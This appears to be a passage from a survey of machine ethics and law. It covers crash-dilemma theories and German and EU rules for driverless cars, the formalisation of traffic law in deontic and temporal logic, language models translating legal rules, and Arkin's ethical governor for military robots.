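The agreement is also less complete than Keeling hopes. If the passengers in the German airliner case were doomed, shooting the plane down was the efficient option, yet the Constitutional Court held that no law could authorise it. Similarly, in *Dudley*, if Parker had been too ill for food to save him, killing him would have been the only efficient choice, but Lord Coleridge would hardly have acquitted Dudley for that reason.

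### Coca-Vila's theory of justification

Ivo Coca-Vila, a criminal lawyer, draws on continental law, especially German law, which has a more elaborate theory of when harming someone is justified. He starts from the principle of autonomy, under which people bear their own bad luck and answer for the dangers they create. Solidarity qualifies this principle, because an innocent person must accept a limited harm if it saves someone else from a much greater one, though nobody has to accept being killed. Coca-Vila also holds that lives can't be added together, so ten people in danger have no stronger claim than one, since each has only one life to lose.

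He tests the theory on five crashes:

1. A car's brakes fail, and it can save its passenger only by killing a pedestrian on the pavement. It must not do so, because the danger is the passenger's bad luck and the pedestrian's life counts for just as much.
2. Ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. It must hit the ten, who caused the danger.
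3. A car can save its passenger only by entering an emergency lane for vehicles that cannot stop, where two children are playing in the sand. It should enter the lane and kill them, because vehicles in trouble are supposed to go there.
4. A careless pedestrian steps out, but braking would kill a motorcyclist who is following too closely. Both are at fault and neither has the better claim, so the car should choose at random.
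5. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists. It should hit the one wearing a helmet if he will suffer only slight injuries. If he might break a bone, it must hit the one without a helmet, who will die.

The theory answers more questions than the nine principles do. It protects the man asleep in the parked car, unless the gap between the pedestrians' 0.8 chance of death and his 0.3 is large enough to justify shifting the danger to him. Coca-Vila counts the degree of danger as part of each person's interest, but he gives no figure for how large the gap must be.

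Many people would reject the results in the second and third crashes, and the fifth is hard to defend even on his own terms, since a life is surely worth far more than a broken bone. He also disagrees with Santoni de Sio about fault, which he thinks can decide who dies. A car would then have to recognise fault in about a second. Its cameras might detect that ten people are running across the road but not that a lorry driver has just waved them over.

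### Can a programmer plead necessity?

Necessity usually requires a present danger that the defendant didn't create, and a proportionate response. Nobody is in danger yet when a programmer writes the code, but a defence lawyer could answer that the relevant moment is the crash itself, and that Lord Justice Brooke did not require a sudden emergency in the conjoined twins' case. The law also distributes other risks of death in advance. Germany has criteria for which patient receives a donated organ, and German police laws authorise an officer to kill a hostage-taker. Neither example fits a crash very well, because the organ criteria distribute help and the police laws target an attacker, while a car may have to kill someone who has done nothing.

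*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) compares a human driver with a programmer. The law may accept a driver's choice to stay on course and kill several pedestrians instead of swerving into one passer-by, because it treats killing as worse than failing to prevent a death. A driver who stays on course because swerving would be suicidal can plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die.

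The programmer has neither defence, because programming a car to go straight is as deliberate as programming it to swerve, and the programmer's own life is not at stake. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no legal system could justify a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger, and they doubt that one could justify killing several to spare one passer-by. But Santoni de Sio's second principle forbids swerving into the passer-by. If both arguments are right, a programmer could not lawfully write any instruction for that crash.

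*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a 2019 paper based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, treats such a contradiction between duties as a defect in the law. Kant thought that killing an innocent person to save oneself was always wrong, but that punishing it was pointless because the threat of a later execution cannot deter someone who is about to drown. This reason for leniency doesn't apply to a carmaker, whose own life is not at risk and which a fine can deter quite easily. According to the paper, the state may not enforce two duties that contradict each other, so a public authority has to choose between them. Either choice would be legitimate, and neighbouring states could choose differently. Until the authority chooses, the carmaker may do as it likes.

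The paper predicts that liability law will fill the gap. Suppose five people are illegally crossing a motorway and a car can avoid them only by killing a motorcyclist. If makers must pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to hit the motorcyclist, because one death costs less than five. If careless victims can claim nothing, makers will program it to hit the five. This account of the incentives is believable, but it leaves out criminal law, under which the victims' carelessness would not normally protect the maker.

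Noah Goodall, who studies the risks of automated driving, imagines a lawsuit in 2034 after a drunk man falls off the pavement in front of a driverless car. No human driver could have reacted in time, but the man's family argues that the car could have swerved across the double yellow line. The court asks what a "reasonable robot" would have done. Under such a standard, the manufacturer would lose the allowance that courts give people who must act in a split second.

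### Leaving the choice to the passenger

Contissa and colleagues suggest giving the choice back to someone whose life is at stake. Their "ethical knob" lets passengers set how much their own lives count compared with other people's. Let *x* be the weight of the passenger's life and 1 − *x* the weight of a stranger's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill the stranger with probability *q*, the car swerves when

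*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*

With *x* = 0.6, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* is 0.7, the right side falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car, with *x* = 0.5, would still swerve. With *x* = 0.99, the car would kill a stranger for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk.

In the three-option crash, the car hits the parked car as long as *x* is below about 0.83. Above that, it drives onto the pavement, because a 50 per cent chance of killing the bystander then counts as less bad than a 10 per cent chance of killing its passenger.

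In surveys from 2015 that Contissa and colleagues describe, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers. Many might refuse to buy a car that could sacrifice them. The knob would let them choose, and those who chose selfish settings would probably pay higher insurance premiums. Legislators or courts would have to set a maximum for *x*, and a maker whose knob allowed a higher value would share the liability.

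The passenger's claim to necessity is less clear than Contissa and colleagues suggest. The passenger's life is at stake, unlike the programmer's. But a passenger who chooses the car's setting before a trip is as calm as the programmer, and can also choose not to travel in a car set to kill strangers. Coca-Vila rejects selfish settings altogether, because wanting to survive does not give a person a right to someone else's life.

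### What Germany made law

In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving published rules for automated cars. Under these rules, protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property, and a car may not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought that nobody could standardise in advance a true choice between one life and another. It accepted that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but perhaps without blame, and it warned against writing that leniency into a car's software.

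The commission struggled with whether the number of victims should matter. Its ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that a general program to reduce injuries may be justifiable. The rule also bars people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. The members could not agree on the reasons. In its report, the commission relies on the airliner judgment but also argues that a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the people it later kills. In the end the commission rejected offsetting but thought it might be permissible to minimise deaths among people who are all already in immediate danger.

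In 2021 the German parliament put part of this into the Road Traffic Act. The current text, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
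- If it must endanger one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Parliament left out the ban on offsetting and the protection for people who are not involved. A 2022 government decree added that a car may not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. Lawyers call this the Mercedes rule because a Mercedes manager appeared to announce in 2016 that the company's cars would save their passengers first. Bert Huang, in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, notes that the manager may have meant only that a car should choose a certain rescue over an uncertain one, and that the company denied any favouritism. The decree seems to make it illegal in Germany to set an ethical knob above 0.5.

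The European Union adopted very similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles in August 2022. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text, as amended to May 2026, an EU approval can be used instead of a German permit, and the three conditions remain in place.

In the three-option crash, a German car should hit the parked car. If it can't, the Act doesn't specify whether it should hit the two pedestrians or the bystander. Swerving onto the pavement might better fit the words "reduce harm", while going straight better fits the commission's concern for people who are not involved, so the manufacturer has to choose. Some lawyers argue that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights supports saving the larger group, but the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on such a crash.

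Even the ban on using personal characteristics is hard to program, because the EU rules also require manufacturers to consider how vulnerable each road user is. A frail man of 85 is more likely to die from a given impact than a man of 25. If an engineer enters an accurate chance of death for each man, age affects the calculation. Entering the same chance for both avoids this but makes the car worse at reducing harm.

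### Does the law change what people think is right?

Legislators might want to consult public opinion before filling these gaps, but the law may already have influenced that opinion. Huang tested this in a survey of 952 American adults. Participants read about Charlie, an artificial intelligence that drives a car. Charlie swerves to avoid a falling tree and is then heading for two cyclists. It can seriously injure both, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger. Before learning that Charlie chose the ditch, each participant read one of three made-up statements about the law, assigned at random.

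| What participants read about the law | Sacrifice morally prohibited | Permissible | Required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars must give priority to their passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Cars must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| No law on the matter | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The share of people who thought the sacrifice morally required rose from 31 per cent under a law that favoured passengers to 45 per cent under one that required minimising casualties. If the law had no effect, a difference that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such surveys. But about 84 per cent of the people who read that the law favoured passengers still found the sacrifice permissible or required, even though Charlie had broken that law.

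Huang points out that this could create a feedback loop, in which a legislature picks a rule, the rule makes people approve of it, and their approval then seems to confirm the choice. The experiment is limited because its participants were volunteers reacting to a story about injuries, not deaths, and because a comprehension question about the law may have hinted at the expected answer. Among those who thought the sacrifice was wrong, 66 per cent held the company that created Charlie partly responsible, 43 per cent the lawmakers, 32 per cent the car's owner and 11 per cent Charlie itself. A maker that installs an ethical knob to pass responsibility to its customers may therefore still get much of the blame.

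### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Many engineers and lawyers think the effort spent on such rules is misplaced. Crashes in which a car has time to choose a victim but not to stop must be very rare, and no car can reliably predict who would survive. Bryant Walker Smith, one of the critics whom Huang cites, complains that the public now expects makers to solve every conceivable dilemma before they may sell a car. If driverless cars turn out to prevent many of the deaths that human error causes, delaying their sale will also mean more deaths.

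The critics are probably right that a maker should spend more on brakes than on programming a car to choose whom to hit. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the German law requires owners to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, which will help show how rare these dilemmas are. Even if they are rare, cars need a rule for them, because a car without one will still hit somebody when a crash is unavoidable.

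A stronger reply is that cars distribute risk all the time. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan give the example of a car driving between a motorcyclist on its left and a lorry on its right. Keeping a little to the left makes the car's passenger safer but puts the motorcyclist in more danger. Suppose the shift lowers the passenger's chance of dying by 1 in 100 million and raises the motorcyclist's by 2 in 100 million. Nobody would notice on a single trip, but over a billion such manoeuvres, it would save about 10 passengers and kill about 20 motorcyclists.

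The law of necessity is little help with this choice, because a driver needs the defence only after breaking the law, and keeping slightly to the left of a lane is legal. The Mercedes rule doesn't clearly apply either, because it covers cases where the car can avoid a collision only by endangering someone else. Traffic law sets some limits, such as a minimum distance when overtaking, but within those limits the maker decides how much risk each person bears.

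## Writing road law as logic and formulas

Most of the deaths a car could cause would come from driving too fast, following too closely or failing to give way, rather than from a choice between victims. Ordinary traffic law covers these three errors, and its rules look much easier to program than the law of necessity. In 2017 Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, examined how easy they are to program by working through Dutch traffic law.

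### Where Dutch traffic law causes trouble

Prakken found a good deal that suits a programmer. The rules are few, they seldom change, and most of them tell drivers what to do in concrete terms, whatever the driver knew or intended. He also found four features that cause trouble:

- The rules have exceptions. Drivers must keep as far right as possible, but not in a motorway traffic jam.
- They conflict. A driver may not block a junction, yet must stop there if a police officer says so. The regulations settle many conflicts by ranking: an officer's instructions outrank signs and rules, and temporary signs outrank permanent ones.
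- Some terms are vague. A driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not "reasonably possible".
- Some terms need common sense. Nobody may cut through a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. People find both easy to recognise, but a car has to identify them from its sensor data.

Dutch law also has a general ban on endangering or obstructing traffic, which can forbid what a detailed rule allows. Police in California once stopped a Google self-driving car that was going 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. A program that checked only the speed limit would have detected no violation, but the car was breaking a California rule against obstructing traffic, and Prakken thinks it would have broken the Dutch ban too.

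He compares three ways to make a car obey all this. Engineers can design the car so that it cannot break the rules, and check the design against a model of the law beforehand, but this works only for situations they can predict. The car can instead carry a written version of the law and reason from it while driving. That helps with unforeseen combinations of rules, but not with deciding whether a manoeuvre would cause "danger". Engineers can also train the car on examples, but then they can test its behaviour without being able to guarantee it.

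Prakken concludes that all three approaches need the law in a formal language. Even engineers who train a car need it, because they must know what is lawful before they can assess the car's behaviour, and what is lawful often depends on which of several rules takes priority.

### Rules addressed to a human driver

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) points out that traffic law has long had separate rules for manufacturers and drivers. Manufacturers have precise rules on how to build brakes, which are fairly easy to formalise, but drivers have to use the brakes with "due care and attention", which is harder to formalise. The paper calls this difference the "semantic normative gap". When a car has no driver, the manufacturer has to deal with this gap.

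Some drivers' duties make little sense for a machine. The British Highway Code tells drivers to use their mirrors, but a car with rear-facing cameras may not need any. Someone or something else must take over other duties. For example, drivers must make sure that children wear seat belts, so legislators will have to decide whether a driverless car should stay still until the belts are fastened or an adult passenger should be responsible.

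Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code. They left out rules that no driverless car needs, such as the one about tinted glasses, and split others into parts. They wrote the resulting 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the conclusions. For example, if visibility is seriously reduced, headlights must be on, which is a legal duty, and fog lights should be on, which is advice.

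They then simulated a car that followed all the rules and a "morally bankrupt" one that followed only those marked "must". The second car stopped at red lights but turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The program's output included a legal duty to be considerate to others, but nobody had defined "considerate", so the duty did not prevent the turn.

The program applies a rule whenever the car's observations include all of the rule's conditions. An extra observation can therefore add a duty but never remove one, so this method can't on its own express an exception, which has to remove a duty when a new fact appears. Collenette and colleagues handle emergencies with a switch to a separate set of rules, and they leave other conflicts for the car to resolve.

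### Exceptions and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions directly. Deontic logic adds symbols for duties to ordinary logic: O(*a*) means that *a* is obligatory and P(*a*) that it is permitted. Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, give way to stronger ones, like the default rules that encode precedents. A ban on crossing a solid line, with an exception for avoiding a collision, looks like this:

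*r*₁: solid line ⇒ O(not cross)

*r*₂: solid line, obstacle ahead, no room to stop ⇒ P(cross)

*r*₂ > *r*₁

On an ordinary drive only *r*₁ applies, so the car must not cross. If a lorry drops its load just ahead, both rules apply and contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, which would make the program useless. In defeasible logic, a conclusion stands only if a stronger applicable rule defeats every applicable rule against it. Since *r*₂ is stronger, the car may cross. Without the priority, neither conclusion would stand, and the program would not settle whether the car may cross.

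A programmer can go on adding rules in the same way:

*r*₃: oncoming vehicle ⇒ O(not cross), with *r*₃ > *r*₂

One more fact, an approaching van, then reverses the conclusion again.

The exception permits the car to cross but doesn't require it to, so if the car is to swerve around the load, the programmer also needs a duty to avoid collisions. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, warn that translating law into instructions can erase the difference between what people ought to do and what they may choose not to do. In their system, when a car cannot fulfil two duties at once, the preferred duty cancels the other. A designer's own preferences count only if legal and ethical principles leave the matter open.

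Priorities can also be written as explicit exceptions, as in "if there is a solid line and no exception applies, do not cross", followed by a list of exceptions. Prakken suggests writing the law with priorities, so that lawyers can compare it with the statute. Software would then convert the priorities into explicit exceptions, so that engineers can trace each behaviour to one rule. Researchers in Australia have encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic and asked experts to judge the results in simulated traffic. The method suits the structure of traffic law well, but it can apply only the exceptions that someone has written.

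### Rules about time

Prakken saw little need to represent time systematically, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. Temporal logic has operators for this, such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "once". *ProbGuard* (2025) gives a rule for traffic lights that looks roughly like this:

G(light green and road clear → F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ car moving)

G means "at every moment", and F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ means "at some moment in the next 100 time units". Together they require the car to set off within that time whenever the light is green and nothing is in the way. A rule for a stop sign could use "once", which refers to the past, to require that whenever the car enters the junction, it has stood still at the line at some moment in the last few seconds.

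A version of temporal logic called signal temporal logic also measures how badly a car breaks a rule. Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 22 metres, and its gaps at three moments are 25, 21 and 23 metres. The margins over the minimum are 3, −1 and 1 metres. The usual score is the lowest margin, −1, so planning software can prefer this drive to one that scores −10.

Researchers can run the same formulas on recordings of human drivers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in German recordings were too close to the car in front about 8 per cent of the time. In both German and Chinese recordings, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. These figures assume a reaction time of one second. An earlier study that left out reaction time found far fewer drivers following too closely, so the number of drivers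 who seem to break the law depends partly on the reaction time researchers choose.

### Choosing which rule to break

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from the self-driving company nuTonomy for choosing the least serious violation. Each rule becomes a function *r*(*x*) that scores how badly a possible course of events *x* violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. A yes-or-no score would work badly because, once a car had to break the limit, slowing down again wouldn't improve its score. For collisions with people, the score could be the energy transferred to their bodies.

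A rulebook ranks these functions. The planning software compares the possible manoeuvres on the highest rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line and hit nothing. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher. A strict ranking also prevents small violations from adding up to outweigh a collision, which could in principle happen with a weighted sum like the formula for speeding and injury.

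A rulebook can leave some rules unranked, such as staying in lane and keeping well clear of parked cars. Censi and colleagues suggest that, ideally, national regulations would set the priorities after public debate, and developers would resolve whatever the regulations leave open.

They also show how a ranking can include fault. If crossing the line would mean hitting an oncoming car, their example rulebook makes the car stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, because it puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ahead of avoiding other collisions. This would help a company limit its liability. But unless a rule about harm ranks higher still, a strict ranking would make the car choose a collision that causes an injury, however serious, but isn't its fault over one that is its fault but only scrapes a door.

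Strict rankings are also hard to compute. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by sorting violations of each rule into levels, combining the levels into one number with the most important rule first, and choosing the plan with the lowest number. Suppose the rules are to avoid collisions, return to the lane and make progress, in that order, with levels from 0 to 9. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a plan to pass it and return but lose some time might score 004. A plan that makes perfect progress but never returns to the lane might score 050, so the planner would choose the first.

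Choosing how wide to make each level is a judgement. Two collision risks in the same level count as equal, so a car may accept the larger one to make better progress, and a wider level lets it accept more extra risk.

### A formula for a safe distance

German law requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify that distance in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, give a formula for such distances in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

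Their starting point was that test drives can't prove a car safe enough. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate, and the count would restart whenever someone changed the planning software. They turned instead to the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and expressed one interpretation of it as mathematics. It consists of five common-sense rules:

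1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not take the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they consider the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates during its response time and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

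*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it is sure to achieve, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². If the engineer assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², then

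*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

If the engineer assumes 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and *d* falls to 22 m, so this one assumption about brakes nearly halves the distance that counts as careful.

Either choice has a drawback. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road would, in the worst case, hit the car in front at about 44 km/h. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps a 40-metre gap, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour, compared with 2,700 at 22 metres. If the front car were assumed to stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65 metres with the other values unchanged.

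Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, possibly different ones for ice or for human drivers. Neither mathematics nor a legal standard such as that of a careful and competent driver supplies them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to prove that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel, but the proof holds equally well for 4 and 6 m/s², as long as the car really brakes that hard. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in deontic logic, as a duty not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between the two as a matter of what a particular society accepts.

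Other papers encode the German distance rule differently. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a similar formula that leaves out the acceleration during the response time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) uses the distance a car covers in three seconds. The table applies each version to the two cars above.

| Version | Assumed rear braking | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second rule | None | 60 m |
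| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| *SanDRA* | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| *SanDRA* | 6 m/s² | 18 m |

A car 30 metres behind another would break the law under three of these versions and obey it under two.

The word "generally" must be translated too. For a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), researchers asked legal experts to define the rule's terms, then wrote one version that identifies cars that definitely comply and another that identifies cars that definitely don't. For example, the version for definite violations covers only cars outside convoys that are travelling faster than 10 m/s, because the rule might not apply to a car setting off in a queue. Some cars fall under neither version. This is a sensible way to handle a vague term, since a carmaker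 can aim for definite compliance while the police pursue only definite violations.

### Language models as translators

Encoding rules by hand is slow, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the law changes, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, in which GPT-4 and an older model translated rules from German law and an international road treaty into temporal logic.

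Language models are very good at translating plain instructions into logical formulas. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system translated 94 to 99 per cent of robot instructions correctly, depending on how strict a target the researchers set, and needed the user's help in fewer than 1 in 200 cases.

Legal text is harder. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. They compared three methods:

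| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| The model identifies who must do what, describes the scene, and then writes the code | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| The model sees 19 examples and translates ordinary English | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| The model sees 19 examples and translates simplified, more formal English | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The step-by-step method did best, but twenty rules are too few to be sure it is better. It differed from the ordinary-English method on five rules and was right on four of them, which could easily be luck.

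One translation turned a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left" into a lane for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule that a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no car will come from the left in the oncoming lane, possibly because the rule gives the driver no instruction. Prolog also has no built-in temporal operators, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban.

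A translation could also be scored as correct without being usable. Two methods got full marks for the rule that a driver may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", although the rule doesn't define those cases. GPT-4.1 often turned a vague phrase into a label such as "safe distance" without adding a number. The best models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but they couldn't get the missing number from the text either, because the text doesn't contain it.

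A car also has to identify which rules apply to the scene in front of it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small language model label each one with the road features it covers. Without special training, the model found nearly all the right labels, but only 19 per cent of the labels it chose were right. It tended to label provisions that mentioned traffic lights as covering junctions, even when they didn't mention junctions. Training the model separately on each label raised the share of correct labels to 76 per cent.

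The system then listed what a car must and must not do in 896 types of scene. Jian and colleagues compared its wording with answers written by people, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls for both wrong and missing words. The system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for bans, while other methods using the same model scored between 0.15 and 0.39. However, shared wording is a rough measure of legal accuracy, because an answer that omits one "unless" can still match almost every word.

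*SanDRA* uses a language model to suggest manoeuvres and separate software to check them against traffic rules that people have already formalised. It avoids simply putting the rules in the model's instructions, because the model might misread them.

Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 self-driving systems in a Chinese national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85 per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. The organisers had designed the scenes to provoke violations, so the figures don't show how often these systems break the law on an ordinary trip. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the systems represent an ambulance or a pedestrian only as an obstacle, with no record of who has the right of way.

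## Weapon software that checks an attack against the law

A weapon can usually hold fire, so its software can block an attack whenever a legal condition isn't met, without having to find a lawful alternative. That is much easier to program than a car's choice between two crashes when it can't avoid both. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, though, for instance if the target is a missile heading for a ship.

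### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with funding from the US Army. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is separate software between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report to the Army, Arkin hoped for robots that could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

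The governor needs three inputs:

- the attack that the robot's control program proposes;
- evidence about the target and its surroundings from sensors, maps and outside intelligence, including how certain the robot is about what the target is;
- a set of constraints, each stored as a logical formula with a description that a person can read.

The laws of war supply permanent prohibitions, which nobody can change without a special two-key authorisation. The rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces on a particular mission when they may or must fire, supply temporary prohibitions and obligations. One permanent prohibition looks roughly like this:

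target identified AND target near a cultural landmark → do not fire

The law behind this formula forbids attacks on cultural property. The formula also forbids attacking an enemy tank parked beside that property, so it is stricter than the law. Somebody still has to define "near" and decide what counts as a landmark.

When the control program proposes an attack, the governor runs four checks.

1. Is the robot certain enough about the target? Operators set the required level before the mission.
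2. Does any prohibition apply? If so, the governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. Does at least one obligation apply, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged"? If not, it blocks the attack.
4. Is there a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without too much harm to civilians?

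The third check restrains the robot more than the law restrains a soldier. The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers but doesn't require them, so a robot that fires only when it is obligated to will pass up many lawful attacks.

For the fourth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others. It then picks the least harmful position and looks up whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's importance, which the prototype graded from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, it tries the next weapon, and if every weapon fails, it blocks the attack.

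| Importance of target | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The governor uses only this table to assess proportionality. Arkin's team acknowledged making up the entries for the demonstration. Levels 3 and 4 give identical results. At level 5, the table allows any amount of civilian harm because "high" has no upper limit, but the treaty makes no such exception for important targets.

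### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They had the control program propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one test the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

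In the other test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The convoy's importance was 2, so the governor could allow only low civilian harm. It selected a 500-pound bomb with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, and permitted the attack after finding a release position that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi.

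The aircraft also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the simulation, each had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy but endangered civilians only within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Firing all four would have given a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, if the missiles' chances were independent. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, but the duty to take precautions requires somebody to consider the missiles. The governor did not evaluate them because its search stops at the first weapon that passes.

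The tests showed that the governor could apply its constraints to facts it had been given, but not that a robot could find out those facts. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a war robot classifies such situations correctly. Arkin's team had acknowledged that correct classification was a major assumption, and expected that sensors would eventually be good enough.

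### After the prototype

Arkin completed the project in 2009, along with a program that warned operators about their responsibility before a mission and another that imitated guilt. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design: "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback."

The governor has had more influence on research. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first working program for ethical reasoning and that Arkin later helped adapt it for healthcare. The healthcare version monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), later designs include a "consequence engine", which simulates the results of each possible action before the robot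 acts, and systems that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit logic about duties. Other researchers have developed ways to prove mathematically that a governor follows its own rules.

*Mechanical Conscience* also points out that governors evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has deviated from acceptable behaviour. This could matter a great deal in war, because Arkin's governor could permit ten attacks that would each cause "low" civilian harm without adding up the deaths.

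*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. AI has improved a lot since then, and a current model could probably predict the effects of a strike much better, but somebody would still have to fill in the table.

### Software that copies a commander's targeting cycle

Commanders in the United States and NATO already plan attacks in a cycle of six steps, with legal tests at most of them. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed building the entire cycle into software. Their paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, matches the steps to the legal tests as follows.

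| Step | What people do now | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Work out what the operation should achieve | None, but the goals affect what a target is worth |
| Targets | Identify possible targets | Is it a military objective? Would another target offer a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? |
| Weapons | Compare weapons and methods | Would the civilian harm be excessive? Could another method reduce it? Is the weapon banned? |
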